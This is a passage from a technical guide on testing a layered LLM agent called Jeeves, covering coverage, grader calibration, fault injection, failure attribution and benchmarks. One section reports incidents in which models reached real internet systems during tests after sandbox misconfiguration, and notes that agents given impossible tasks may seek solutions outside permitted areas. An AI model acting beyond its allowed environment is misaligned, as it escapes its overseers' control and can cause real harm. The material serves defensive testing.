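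Tests can reach high coverage without checking the results. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) point out that test files without explicit assertions run code without verifying its behaviour, so a team that only counts test files overestimates how much it has verified. Even a perfect mutation score doesn't show whether necessary code is missing. If the engineer had forgotten to compare the amounts, two tests of the payee could score 100% on all three measures, and Jeeves would still pay the $240.

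### How well developers test the code around the LLM

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, applied these measures to ten widely used open-source agent systems, including OpenHands, OpenClaw and Kimi Code. They concentrated on LLM-dependent harness code, which they define as

$$\mathrm{LDH}(A)=\{h\in H(A)\mid \exists\, s\in S_{\mathrm{LLM}}:\ s\to_d h\}$$

H(A) is the set of statements in agent A's harness, and S_LLM is the set of statements that call an LLM. The arrow means that statement *h* depends on statement *s*, directly or through other statements. Jeeves's payment check would qualify because it acts on a request that an LLM wrote, but code that only loads the settings would not.

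On average, this code made up 22% of the lines in the ten systems but 32% of the branches, so it contains a disproportionate share of the decisions. The developers' own tests exercised less than half of it:

| Measure, for LLM-dependent harness code | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 44% | 5% (RD-Agent) | 93% (Kimi Code) |
| Branch coverage | 41% | 7% (RD-Agent) | 83% (Kimi Code) |
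| Mutation score | 34% | 4% (RD-Agent) | 71% (Kimi Code) |

About 38% of the seeded faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the fault. Even Kimi Code's tests, which ran 93% of the lines, missed 29% of the faults.

Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's better results partly to its reusable mocks. All ten systems use mocks extensively, but Kimi Code's produce LLM responses with the right fields, in a valid order, along with the matching agent state. OpenClaw's developers build theirs more or less case by case, which makes it laborious to reach code deep inside the harness. Jeeves's team would therefore benefit from building its mock owner, repairer and bank once and sharing them across all the tests.

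The researchers also classified 700 decisions in this code by hand. The tests produced every outcome for only 26% of them and no outcome for 50%. Policy guards, the category that resembles Jeeves's payment check, had the best coverage, with 15 of 30 fully covered. Orchestration, which includes the kind of task switching that ACE gives to its Cognitive Control Layer, had the worst, with 14 of 98. This gap is worrying because Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), who studied 8,710 developer discussions in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, found that 25.6% of the reported problems concerned when a task should end. The two studies cover different projects, but they suggest that Jeeves's team should test early what makes the robot stop ringing repairers.

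Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, a program that uses an LLM to write tests for harness code that existing tests miss. It instructs the LLM to respect the contracts between components and lets it look up the relevant definitions. With two hours per project, it raised line coverage of LLM-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points and branch coverage by 25. Without contract support, the gains were about half as large.

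Coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs, so the researchers also tried HarnessTester on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and that no existing test could expose. Each test generator received the location of the faulty code but no description of the bug or its repair. A bug counted as found if a generated test failed on the old version and passed on the repaired one, and a person confirmed that the test had exposed the same fault. HarnessTester missed 207 of the bugs but found 43, a large improvement over the best rival, which found 2. Without the contract support, HarnessTester found 15.

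HarnessTester found 122 bugs in current versions of the systems, of which 88 were previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of these by the time of the paper. One bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser and masks passwords when it saves a history of its actions. The masking code handled lists but not lists inside lists, so a password could remain readable in the saved file. Jeeves's traces will contain bank details, so a similar fault there would make the team's test records a security risk.

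### What developers test and what they neglect

In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what developers test in 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. They classified samples of the tests by hand, including 382 of the 110,891 test functions in the applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflows, less than 5% to LLM-driven planning and about 1% to prompts. Methods designed for output that varies between runs were also rare, at around 1%. Developers preferred to loosen familiar checks, for instance by accepting any answer from a list.

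This is partly sensible, because tools are easy to test exactly and many agent failures are ordinary software bugs. But it leaves a gap, which Hasan and colleagues illustrate with an imagined smart-home agent. When its user says "It's too dark to read", the agent turns on the lights. After an unannounced update to the model, it sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on instead. The tools still work, so their tests would all pass. The layer that holds Jeeves's principles is largely a prompt, and prompts are among the parts that developers test least.

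Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, summarise *Tangent* (first author Rangeet Pan), another study of open-source agents. Only about 7–8% of the tests in that study concerned qualities such as security, speed or recovery from failure, and most of those were about security. Huo and colleagues add that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Teams rely on their own judgement about unusual cases and acceptable failure rates.

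Dai and colleagues found tests related to security or safety in 61% of their projects. This is compatible with the apparently worse figure in *Tangent*, because Dai and colleagues counted projects with at least one such test, whereas *Tangent* counted individual tests. Only 8 of the 157 projects had tests for prompt injection (text placed in what an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions) or similar attacks. All these studies cover public code, so they could miss tests that companies keep private.

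### The layer that holds the principles

Suppose the contract for Jeeves's Aspirational Layer requires it to take a proposed instruction with the relevant facts and return "allow", "decline" or "ask the owner" with a short reason. The team holds the LLM version and the text of the principles constant, clears the memory, and uses a stand-in for the Global Strategy Layer to deliver the instructions.

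A panel writes the instructions and agrees on the right verdicts before testing begins. Pairs of similar instructions with opposite verdicts are especially useful. For example, "Ask the repairer for a discount" is acceptable, but "Promise the repairer $180, then pay him half" is not. If Jeeves declines both, it may be reacting to any mention of haggling, and if it allows both, it has missed the deceit. Pairs are also better evidence than Jeeves's stated reason, because they show whether its verdict changes when the morally relevant fact changes.

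*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses a recorded trace to score an agent's planning, memory and tool use separately. A team can use this method when it can't easily isolate a layer. *AgentAudit* also has a category called "safe by incompetence" for agents that avoid a harmful act only because they misunderstood the task. A Jeeves that refuses to cheat the repairer because it couldn't parse the sentence would be in this category.

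The earlier claim was that Jeeves declines at least 95% of unacceptable instructions and at most 5% of acceptable ones. For each half of that claim, the panel needs at least 59 different instructions with no wrong verdict, or 93 with one wrong verdict, to support it with 95% confidence. The team might run each instruction five times and count it as failed if any answer is wrong. This rule is stricter than the claim requires, but it makes an unreliable verdict less likely to pass by luck.

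Rewording a case tests whether the verdict depends on irrelevant details. The right verdict shouldn't change if the owner is called Priya instead of Tom, or if the facts arrive in a different order. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which checks two outputs against each other instead of against a known answer. Huo and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for testing agents because it tolerates harmless variation.

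The code that reads the verdict needs its own exact tests. An LLM might answer "Decline, unless the owner insists", or leave out the verdict. The code should treat anything it doesn't recognise as a refusal or a question for the owner. Nearly half of the decisions Xiong and colleagues classified were checks of this sort, on whether a value was present and had the right form. Developers had fully covered only 22% of them.

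### When the grader is wrong

Code can compare a verdict with the panel's answer, but some clauses need judgement, such as "never mislead the repairer". Teams often give this work to an LLM grader because people are slow and expensive. Suppose that Jeeves breaks the rule in 1% of runs, and that the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. In 10,000 runs, the results would on average be:

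| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 495 (about 85%) are false, even though the grader classifies nearly 95% of the runs correctly. The observed violation rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate.

If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total. Let θ be the true pass rate, *q*₁ the probability that the grader passes a good run and *q*₀ the probability that it fails a bad one. The observed pass rate *p* combines good runs that the grader passes and bad runs that it wrongly passes:

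$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example, *p* is 0.9415, *q*₀ is 0.90 and *q*₁ is 0.95, which gives 0.8415/0.85 = 0.99, the true pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The team estimates *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a calibration set, a sample of runs that both people and the grader have judged.

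The correction can greatly change a result. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it passes 30% of an agent's answers, the corrected pass rate is zero, because the grader would pass that many even if every answer were bad.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that when violations are rare, the correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. In the Jeeves example, if the grader flags 4.5% of clean runs instead of 5%, the corrected violation rate is 1.6% instead of 1%. If it flags 5.5%, the corrected rate is 0.4%. With 200 human-checked clean runs, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of more than 3 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take roughly 250,000 checked runs, so the correction can't practically support a claim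 about one violation in 1,000.

A better method for rare violations is to have people read every flagged run. They would confirm 90 of the 585, and dividing by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 100 violations. False flags then add reading time but don't distort the estimate. The team still has to measure the catch rate, for example by planting known violations, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. Where possible, code should check the runs first. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses mechanical checks to set a lower bound on violations and a model to judge the remaining runs. It reports its main results without the correction, which it uses only to test how sensitive those results are to the judge's errors.

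The grader's error rates can also change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a team can reuse a calibration for a different model only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both. A new LLM in Jeeves might mislead repairers more subtly than the old one, so the team should recalibrate after switching LLMs. The correction also becomes unstable when *q*₀ + *q*₁ is close to 1, because the grader is then little better than chance.

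A formula cannot correct the results of a grader that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering agent that, like Jeeves, must get confirmation before it acts. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers found 23 defects. The LLM grader had detected many problems of this kind. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts, but it put 113 of them under "brand voice" because none of its three scoring categories covered broken rules. The gate also did not use the grader's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded condition.

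Jeeves's grader should therefore answer a separate yes-or-no question for each clause of the contract. Before relying on the grader, the team should feed it an obvious violation and confirm that the test run fails.

### Stand-ins, shared models and wrong contracts

A stand-in can be easier to handle than the component it replaces. A scripted repairer sends tidy invoices and answers the question Jeeves asked, while a real one may send a photograph of a handwritten bill. A real Global Strategy Layer may leave the price until the fourth paragraph. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examines this weakness in stand-ins written by LLMs, which may run without errors yet misrepresent the real component. Recording messages from real runs helps, as long as the team replaces the recordings whenever the neighbouring layer changes. The team can also run the real neighbour through the tests its stand-in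 passes to check whether the two still behave alike.

Separate tests also can't show how often layers that run on the same LLM make the same mistake. The team can measure this by sending the same forged approvals to the Aspirational Layer and the Cognitive Control Layer and counting how many both accept. A grader built on that LLM may accept them too, so people should label these cases.

Finally, a contract can have gaps, like the earlier specification that left out the amount. The payment contract above sets no time limit on approvals. Suppose the owner approves a $180 repair in March, then fixes the dishwasher herself and forgets to tell Jeeves. In June the repairer sends a bill by mistake, and Jeeves pays it, as the contract allows.

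Tests can also raise false alarms. Seven of HarnessTester's apparent finds among the 250 old bugs were wrong, typically because the generated test broke a real contract or assumed one that didn't exist. One test left out a required command and expected the code to fall back on undocumented behaviour. So when a component test fails, the team has to check the test and its contract as well as the code. To find gaps like the missing expiry date, the team can ask a few owners to read the payment contract and describe when they would want their money back.

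## Testing the layers together

Jeeves can overpay for a repair even when every layer passes its own tests. Suppose the owner answers a quote with "Fine, go ahead with the $180". The Executive Function Layer's contract requires it to record a payee, an appliance and a spending limit, and it records the household's $300 repair budget as the limit. The repairer then bills $240, and Jeeves pays because the payment code finds that the bill is below the recorded limit, so no layer has broken its contract. This is the decomposition mismatch that Mirto and colleagues describe.

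### Connecting the layers one at a time

A team could connect all six layers at once and order a repair, but any of them might then be responsible for a failure. Adding them gradually narrows the search:

1. Connect two layers. The Cognitive Control and Task Prosecution Layers make a good first pair because they are closest to the bank. Let them exchange real messages, keep stand-ins for everything else, and rerun the component tests through the pair.
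2. Add the next layer up. Rerun the earlier cases and write new ones for the new hand-over. If a case that passed yesterday fails today, the new layer or its hand-over is the likeliest cause.
3. When all six layers work together, run complete repairs with a mock owner, repairer and bank.
4. Record a trace of every run, and check each hand-over as well as the final result.

Six stacked layers have five hand-overs between neighbours. There are four more if the Aspirational Layer can also address every other layer directly, as one reading of the ACE description allows.

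For someone to replay the run later, the trace has to contain every message with its sender and recipient, the exact text of each LLM call, the results of tool calls, whatever each layer read from or wrote to memory, and the software versions and random seeds.

Ordinary code can do many of the hand-over checks. *Maat* (2026) describes fixed rules that test whether a message has its required fields and whether details stay consistent from one hand-over to the next. For Jeeves, the payee, appliance and amount should stay the same from the owner's reply to the payment request. A rule that checked this would have stopped the overpayment when $180 turned into $300. Checking whether a summary has kept the meaning of a plan requires a grader.

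The hand-over results are most informative when they differ from the final result. If a repair succeeds despite a bad hand-over, either a later layer fixed the error or Jeeves was lucky, and the trace should show which. If a repair fails although every hand-over passed, a contract probably lacks a clause.

### The arithmetic of six layers

Suppose each layer does its part of a repair correctly 98% of the time, failures are independent, and nothing repairs them. The chance that all six succeed is

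$$0.98^6 \approx 0.886$$

or about 89%. This already falls short of the claim that Jeeves completes at least 90% of repairs, which would require about 98.3% from each layer. It also assumes that each layer acts only once. If all five steps of a repair pass through all six layers, there are 30 chances to fail and the figure drops to 55%.

The true figure depends on how the failures relate to each other. Some illustrative variations, with each layer acting once:

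| Assumption | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, no repairs | 89% |
| No two layers ever fail in the same run | 88% |
| All six layers fail in the same runs | 98% |
| Later layers repair half the errors of the first five | 93% |
| Each of the five hand-overs adds a 1% chance of failure | 84% |
| Five layers manage only 95% on real messages from their neighbours | 76% |

Later layers often repair errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several LLM agents discuss a question over multiple rounds. In a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The biggest difference was in persistent wrong framing, which appeared in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. However,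 debaters may correct each other more easily than layers with separate jobs do, because debaters all work on the same question.

If one LLM misreads a handwritten price in every layer, the failures fall in the same runs, which leaves more runs clean. As long as each layer still succeeds 98% of the time, the overall success rate is therefore higher than if the layers failed independently. But a layer that makes the same mistake as its neighbour won't repair it, so the team shouldn't count on the 93% in the table. Pitre and colleagues found that teams built from a single model had more recovery failures than mixed teams, though fewer communication failures.

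Errors can also compound across layers. The 98% comes from component tests that used stand-ins for the adjacent layers. If a real layer sends vaguer messages than its stand-in did, the next layer may perform worse and pass on messages that are vaguer still.

The team can use the table as a rough diagnostic. If each layer still succeeds in 98% of runs and the hand-overs add no failures, the whole system must succeed in at least 88%, because six layers that each fail 2% of the time can spoil at most 12% of runs. If Jeeves completes only 160 of 200 repairs (80%), chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. More likely, the layers do worse together than alone, or the hand-overs are causing failures.

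### How systems of several agents fail

The best-known evidence on such failures comes from multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents with different roles exchange messages, much as ACE's layers do. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, assembled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 modes in three groups. The examples from Jeeves are additions:

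| Group | Failure modes | Example in Jeeves |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not recognising when to stop | Jeeves rings the same repairer four times |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's stated reasoning | The Agent Model Layer has a record that the bank login expired but doesn't pass it on |
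| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly | Jeeves reports success because an invoice arrived, although the dishwasher still leaks |

Misalignment between agents accounted for about a third of the failures. Three annotators labelled 15 traces and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). An LLM did the large-scale labelling and agreed less closely with people, at 0.77. Its errors therefore affect the reported frequencies, but the list of failure modes is still a useful source of test cases.

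Not every failure mode will apply to every build. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that losing history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps depend on a shared process, and do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context. Jeeves's team should therefore check whether its layers share one conversation.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two of the systems by improving their design. ChatDev, which imitates a software company, completed 25.0% of its tasks at first, 34.4% with clearer prompts and 40.6% with a redesigned workflow, so it still failed on most of them. AG2, which they tested on mathematics, improved from about 84% to 89%.

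Their traces came from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all well behind the leading models of December 2026. Work with newer models suggests that verification is still a weak point. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations, and found that incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B.

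In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. They kept the model, tools and prompt template constant and changed only how the agents coordinated. When the agents worked in sequence, later stages did not check the evidence from earlier ones. None of the differences between the five arrangements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This kind of comparison could show whether ACE's layers help, but it would need more than 100 tasks.

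All such taxonomies share another problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who labels a finished transcript can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that occurred alongside it. Incorrect verification also appears in many successful runs, which supports their argument. To establish a cause, the team has to intervene in a run.

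### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately breaking a part or a message to see how the rest responds. Some faults for Jeeves:

| Fault | How the team injects it | What Jeeves should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | Drop the owner's approval between two layers | Ask again, and pay nothing meanwhile |
| Lost confirmation | Let the mock bank move the money but send no reply | Look up the payment before trying again; pay once |
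| Stale memory | Restore a March approval that the owner has since withdrawn | Ask the owner for a new approval |
| Failed tool | Make the repairer search return an empty list instead of an error | Try another source; don't report that no repairers exist |
| Contradictory order | Have one owner approve the quote and the other reject it | Pause and ask both |

The lost confirmation is especially worth testing because retrying after a failure, a sensible habit, causes the double payment. An empty list is a harder test than an error message because it gives Jeeves no sign that the search failed. Huo and colleagues warn that agents can fail silently in this way, and that the consequences can become visible only many steps later.

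The team should inject one fault at a time, run the same tasks without it for comparison, and check the trace to confirm that the fault took effect. For example, dropping a message doesn't test the next layer if that layer has already received a copy. Each faulty run can end in recovery, a safe stop or a wrong action. The team should count these separately, since a safe stop is acceptable when the task is a payment but tiresome if every minor delay causes one.

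Fault injection also supplies a number that the arithmetic above had to assume. If the team plants 100 wrong amounts in the Executive Function Layer's messages and later layers correct 40, the repair rate for that error is about 40%. The plan itself deserves the same treatment. In a study of about 10,000 runs that Huo and colleagues cite, a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan at all. Jeeves's team could therefore compare a good plan, a damaged plan and no plan on the same repairs. (Messages that somebody has written to deceive Jeeves are a matter for red teaming.)

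### Long runs and accumulated memory

Testing Jeeves with an empty memory is realistic only for its first day. After a year it will have stored old quotes, preferences and approvals, some of them wrong. For example, the owner might say in January that "anything under $200 is fine", meaning the dishwasher. If a boiler repairer quotes $190 in August, Jeeves could mistake that remark for approval.

A direct test is to simulate a year of 12 repairs in one household, then repeat each repair with an empty memory. If the August repair fails only in the year-long simulation, the accumulated memory is the likely cause, though the team should repeat the comparison. Changing the order of the repairs also helps separate the effect of a long memory from that of a difficult boiler.

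The effect can be large for software agents. In ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers restored correct code before each one, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures.

In another experiment they cite, researchers placed identical wrong claims in mathematics and logic problems, either as the model's own earlier thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as a message. If Jeeves's layers share an LLM and a conversation, clearly labeling each message with its sender may make mistakes easier to catch.

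Long runs yield little evidence for the resources they use. Each simulated year counts as one run, so fifty years without an unauthorised payment support only the claim that fewer than about 6% of years contain one.

### Finding the layer responsible

When a run fails, the team can correct one message, let Jeeves continue from there, and see whether the result changes. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, give the formal version of this test. Let $\tilde\tau_t$ be the run that follows if someone corrects step $t$ and leaves everything before it unchanged, and let $Z$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The root cause is the earliest step whose correction rescues the run:

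$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tilde\tau_t)=1\,\}$$

For the $240 payment, the team restores the state just before the Executive Function Layer recorded the approval, changes $300 to $180, and lets the agent continue. The payment code now rejects the invoice, and Jeeves asks the owner. If correcting earlier messages doesn't help, the fault is in that record.

A failed run may contain several steps that pass this test, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges. An instruction from the Cognitive Control Layer to compare the invoice with the quote would also have prevented the overpayment. Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and the best step to fix may be a later one, where one check can catch errors from several sources. Sometimes no single correction rescues the run, because either of two errors is enough to make it fail.

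One successful replay could also be luck. The team should replay the run perhaps 20 times with the correction and 20 times without it. If Jeeves succeeds in 17 corrected replays and 3 uncorrected ones (illustrative figures), the message mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) makes a similar comparison by resampling one step and measuring the shift in outcomes, but its validation covers only synthetic cases.

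The replay has to restore the surroundings as well as the messages. If Jeeves has already paid $240, correcting the approval afterwards creates a situation that could never have occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that even a careful snapshot can be incomplete. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed program in place of an LLM. The restored states looked identical to the saved ones, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had omitted the random number generator's position in its sequence. Restoring that position too made all 24 continuations match.

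The restored copies always agreed with each other and the final scores never differed, so comparing copies or scores would not have revealed the problem. Jeeves's team should therefore replay some runs with no correction and compare them step by step with the originals. Provider-hosted LLMs may not allow exact replay, in which case the team can compare success rates over many runs instead.

Replaying every step is slow, so researchers have tried having LLMs read the trace to find the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, on which the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on the same benchmark with a method that maps how steps depend on each other. Averaged over six LLMs, it found the right step in 45% of short traces, which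 had about 9 steps, and 21% of long ones, which had about 52. With GPT-5, the figures were 48% and 24%. Jin and colleagues, who train a model on an LLM's internal activations, improved on the strongest method in their own comparison by 6 and 9 percentage points on the two sets.

Most answers for long traces are therefore wrong, at least with the models in these studies. But a random guess among 52 steps would be right only 2% of the time, so automated attribution is useful for choosing which steps to replay first. The team can measure how accurate attribution is on Jeeves by injecting its own faults. *Who&When Pro* (2026) built 12,326 failed runs, each by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error, and kept only errors that changed the outcome. Because the researchers planted each error, they knew which step caused the failure.

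### Testing the test environment

All of this assumes that the mock bank is the only bank Jeeves can reach. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic's earlier *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

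Reviewing traces afterwards is a poor substitute. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had missed.

Jeeves's tests could similarly email a real repairer or spend real money. Before each batch, an engineer should try to reach the real bank, the telephone network, the email server and an outside website from inside the test machine. All four attempts should fail. The machine should hold no working payment credentials, which would limit the damage if the engineer missed a route out. The engineer should then make one forbidden call to confirm that the monitor stops the run.

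Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends stating limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. If the environment's isolation fails, the claim "you have no internet access" becomes false, but the instruction "do not contact anyone outside this list" still applies. It also recommends that testers confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task may look for a solution outside the permitted area.

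For Jeeves, that means having a person or a simple script complete every test repair with the mock services. A script that does nothing should fail every repair. If it passes one, or if neither a person nor a simple script can complete one, the team has to fix the environment before using its results to evaluate Jeeves.

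## Choosing and reading benchmarks

Simulated repairs show how Jeeves performs on tasks that its own team invented. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, also lets the team compare Jeeves with other agents. Shapiro and colleagues chose the Atari games and AI2-THOR, a simulated home. Their measures are accumulated reward, task accuracy and goal completion rate.

### The Atari games and AI2-THOR

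In the Atari suite, an agent sees the screen of an old video game, chooses joystick moves and collects points as its reward. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human reference score on all 57 games in 2020, so the suite now does little to distinguish strong agents from one another. Newer games are becoming less useful for the same reason. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on unfamiliar interactive games.

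Atari games could show whether the layers stay coordinated over a long sequence of actions, and whether the Cognitive Control Layer changes its approach after repeated failures. But they would be expensive to run, because half an hour of play has 108,000 frames. If the agent acts on every fourth frame and each of the six layers calls an LLM once per action, one game takes 162,000 calls.

AI2-THOR is closer to Jeeves's work. An agent moves through simulated rooms, opens cupboards and handles objects, so testers can see whether its plan becomes a workable sequence of actions and whether it notices when an action fails. AI2-THOR has no single current score because researchers build their own tasks in it. Household tasks like these can show what a component contributes. In *BrainMem* (2026), adding three kinds of memory to an agent raised its success rate from 64% to 76%. For example, the agent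 remembered to put an object in the sink before turning on the tap.

Neither Atari nor AI2-THOR tests the agent's principles. Atari games count points however the agent gets them, and an agent without an Aspirational Layer might score higher because it devotes no resources to moral judgement. A standard chore in AI2-THOR gives the agent no reason to refuse. The benchmarks also don't test self-knowledge, which is the job of the Agent Model Layer, because all the tasks are meant to be ones the agent can do. The team could test it by disabling the simulated arm in some runs and giving credit when the agent asks for help.

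The three measures have a similar gap. The completion rate does not distinguish a Jeeves that finds no repairer from one that pays a fraudster, because both fail to complete the goal.

### Matching the benchmark to the claim

The team should start from a claim and look for a benchmark that could refute it. τ-bench, which has an agent handle refunds and booking changes for simulated customers under a company's rules, is a good candidate for the payment claim. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used it to count violations such as unauthorised changes and incorrect amounts. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in all the models tested, so the benchmark is relevant to a robot that might pay $240 on a $180 approval.

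| What Jeeves has to do | Possible benchmark | What the benchmark leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Handle money under rules | τ-bench | A long relationship with one household |
| Find and compare repairers | GAIA, which requires web browsing, files and reasoning in several steps | Payments and other irreversible actions |
| Fill in forms and use a calendar | OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use | The owner's approval |
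| Finish a whole job to a client's standard | Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects | Repairs; most projects are design, media or data work |
| Do physical chores | AI2-THOR | Strangers, money and permission |

Current scores on these benchmarks differ widely. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task. On the Remote Labor Index, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Neither score can be used to predict how many repairs Jeeves will complete, but the low Remote Labor Index score is a reason not to assume that an agent that is good at separate steps can deliver a finished job.

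An index that merges many benchmarks tests a specific claim even less directly. Lee breaks down one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering. For the corrigibility claim, the team will probably have to write its own tasks, because the right answer depends on Jeeves's principles and on who gave the instruction.

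### Separating the architecture from the LLM

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a software-repair test on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. The team therefore can't credit ACE's layers with a high score until it has run the same LLM without them:

1. Fix the LLM version, tools, tasks, time limit and spending per task.
2. Run a simple agent loop, in which one LLM chooses an action, reads the result and repeats until it is finished.
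3. Run the full architecture on the same tasks.
4. Remove one layer at a time and run the tasks again.
5. Repeat all of this with a second LLM, preferably from another developer.

Both versions should keep the payment check, since any agent could have one. They should also have the same token budget. If six layers use five times as many tokens as the simple loop, the loop should be allowed to use the difference to check its work or try again. Otherwise the team may credit the layers with a benefit that came from using more tokens. A simple loop can perform almost as well as a more elaborate design. In the software-repair results that Guo and colleagues collected, models from the Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 generation scored 76.8% in a minimal harness and 77.6% in a much fuller one.

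Comparing Jeeves with a published score can't replace running both versions. In *UniACE* (unrelated to the ACE framework), Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61% to 20% in the original setup but lost by 29% to 56% in the shared one. Inspection of the runs suggested that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed tool calls or broke the required format. These models are old, but a new layered agent could have the same trouble with a benchmark's message format.

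Overhead needs a similar comparison. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) sent the question "What is 2+2?" to the same LLM through several frameworks. Concordia took 30.6 seconds, about 60 times as long as a direct call. A minimal agent with the same basic design avoided most of that delay, so most of the delay came from Concordia's implementation. A minimal six-layer agent could show whether the complaint about ACE's overhead applies to its design or only to existing implementations.

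### Removing layers

Removing a middle layer breaks the chain of messages, so the team has to replace the layer with code that forwards each message unchanged. The Task Prosecution Layer has to stay because no other layer can act.

Before removing a layer, the team should check that it does anything. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) audited 25 modules in an LLM agent that were named after ideas from cognitive science. One was a 15-stage pipeline that ended in a single LLM call and never read seven of its intermediate results. Another used a random number as its measure of originality. Removing such a module would show nothing about the idea it was named after.

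Removing layers one at a time can also miss interactions between them. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested a small model with a ledger and a file of lessons. The ledger alone made no detectable difference, but the two together raised the score by 0.076 on development tasks and 0.092 on held-out tasks. Jeeves has five removable layers, so there are ten pairs and 32 possible combinations. The team can test only the pairs that exchange the most information.

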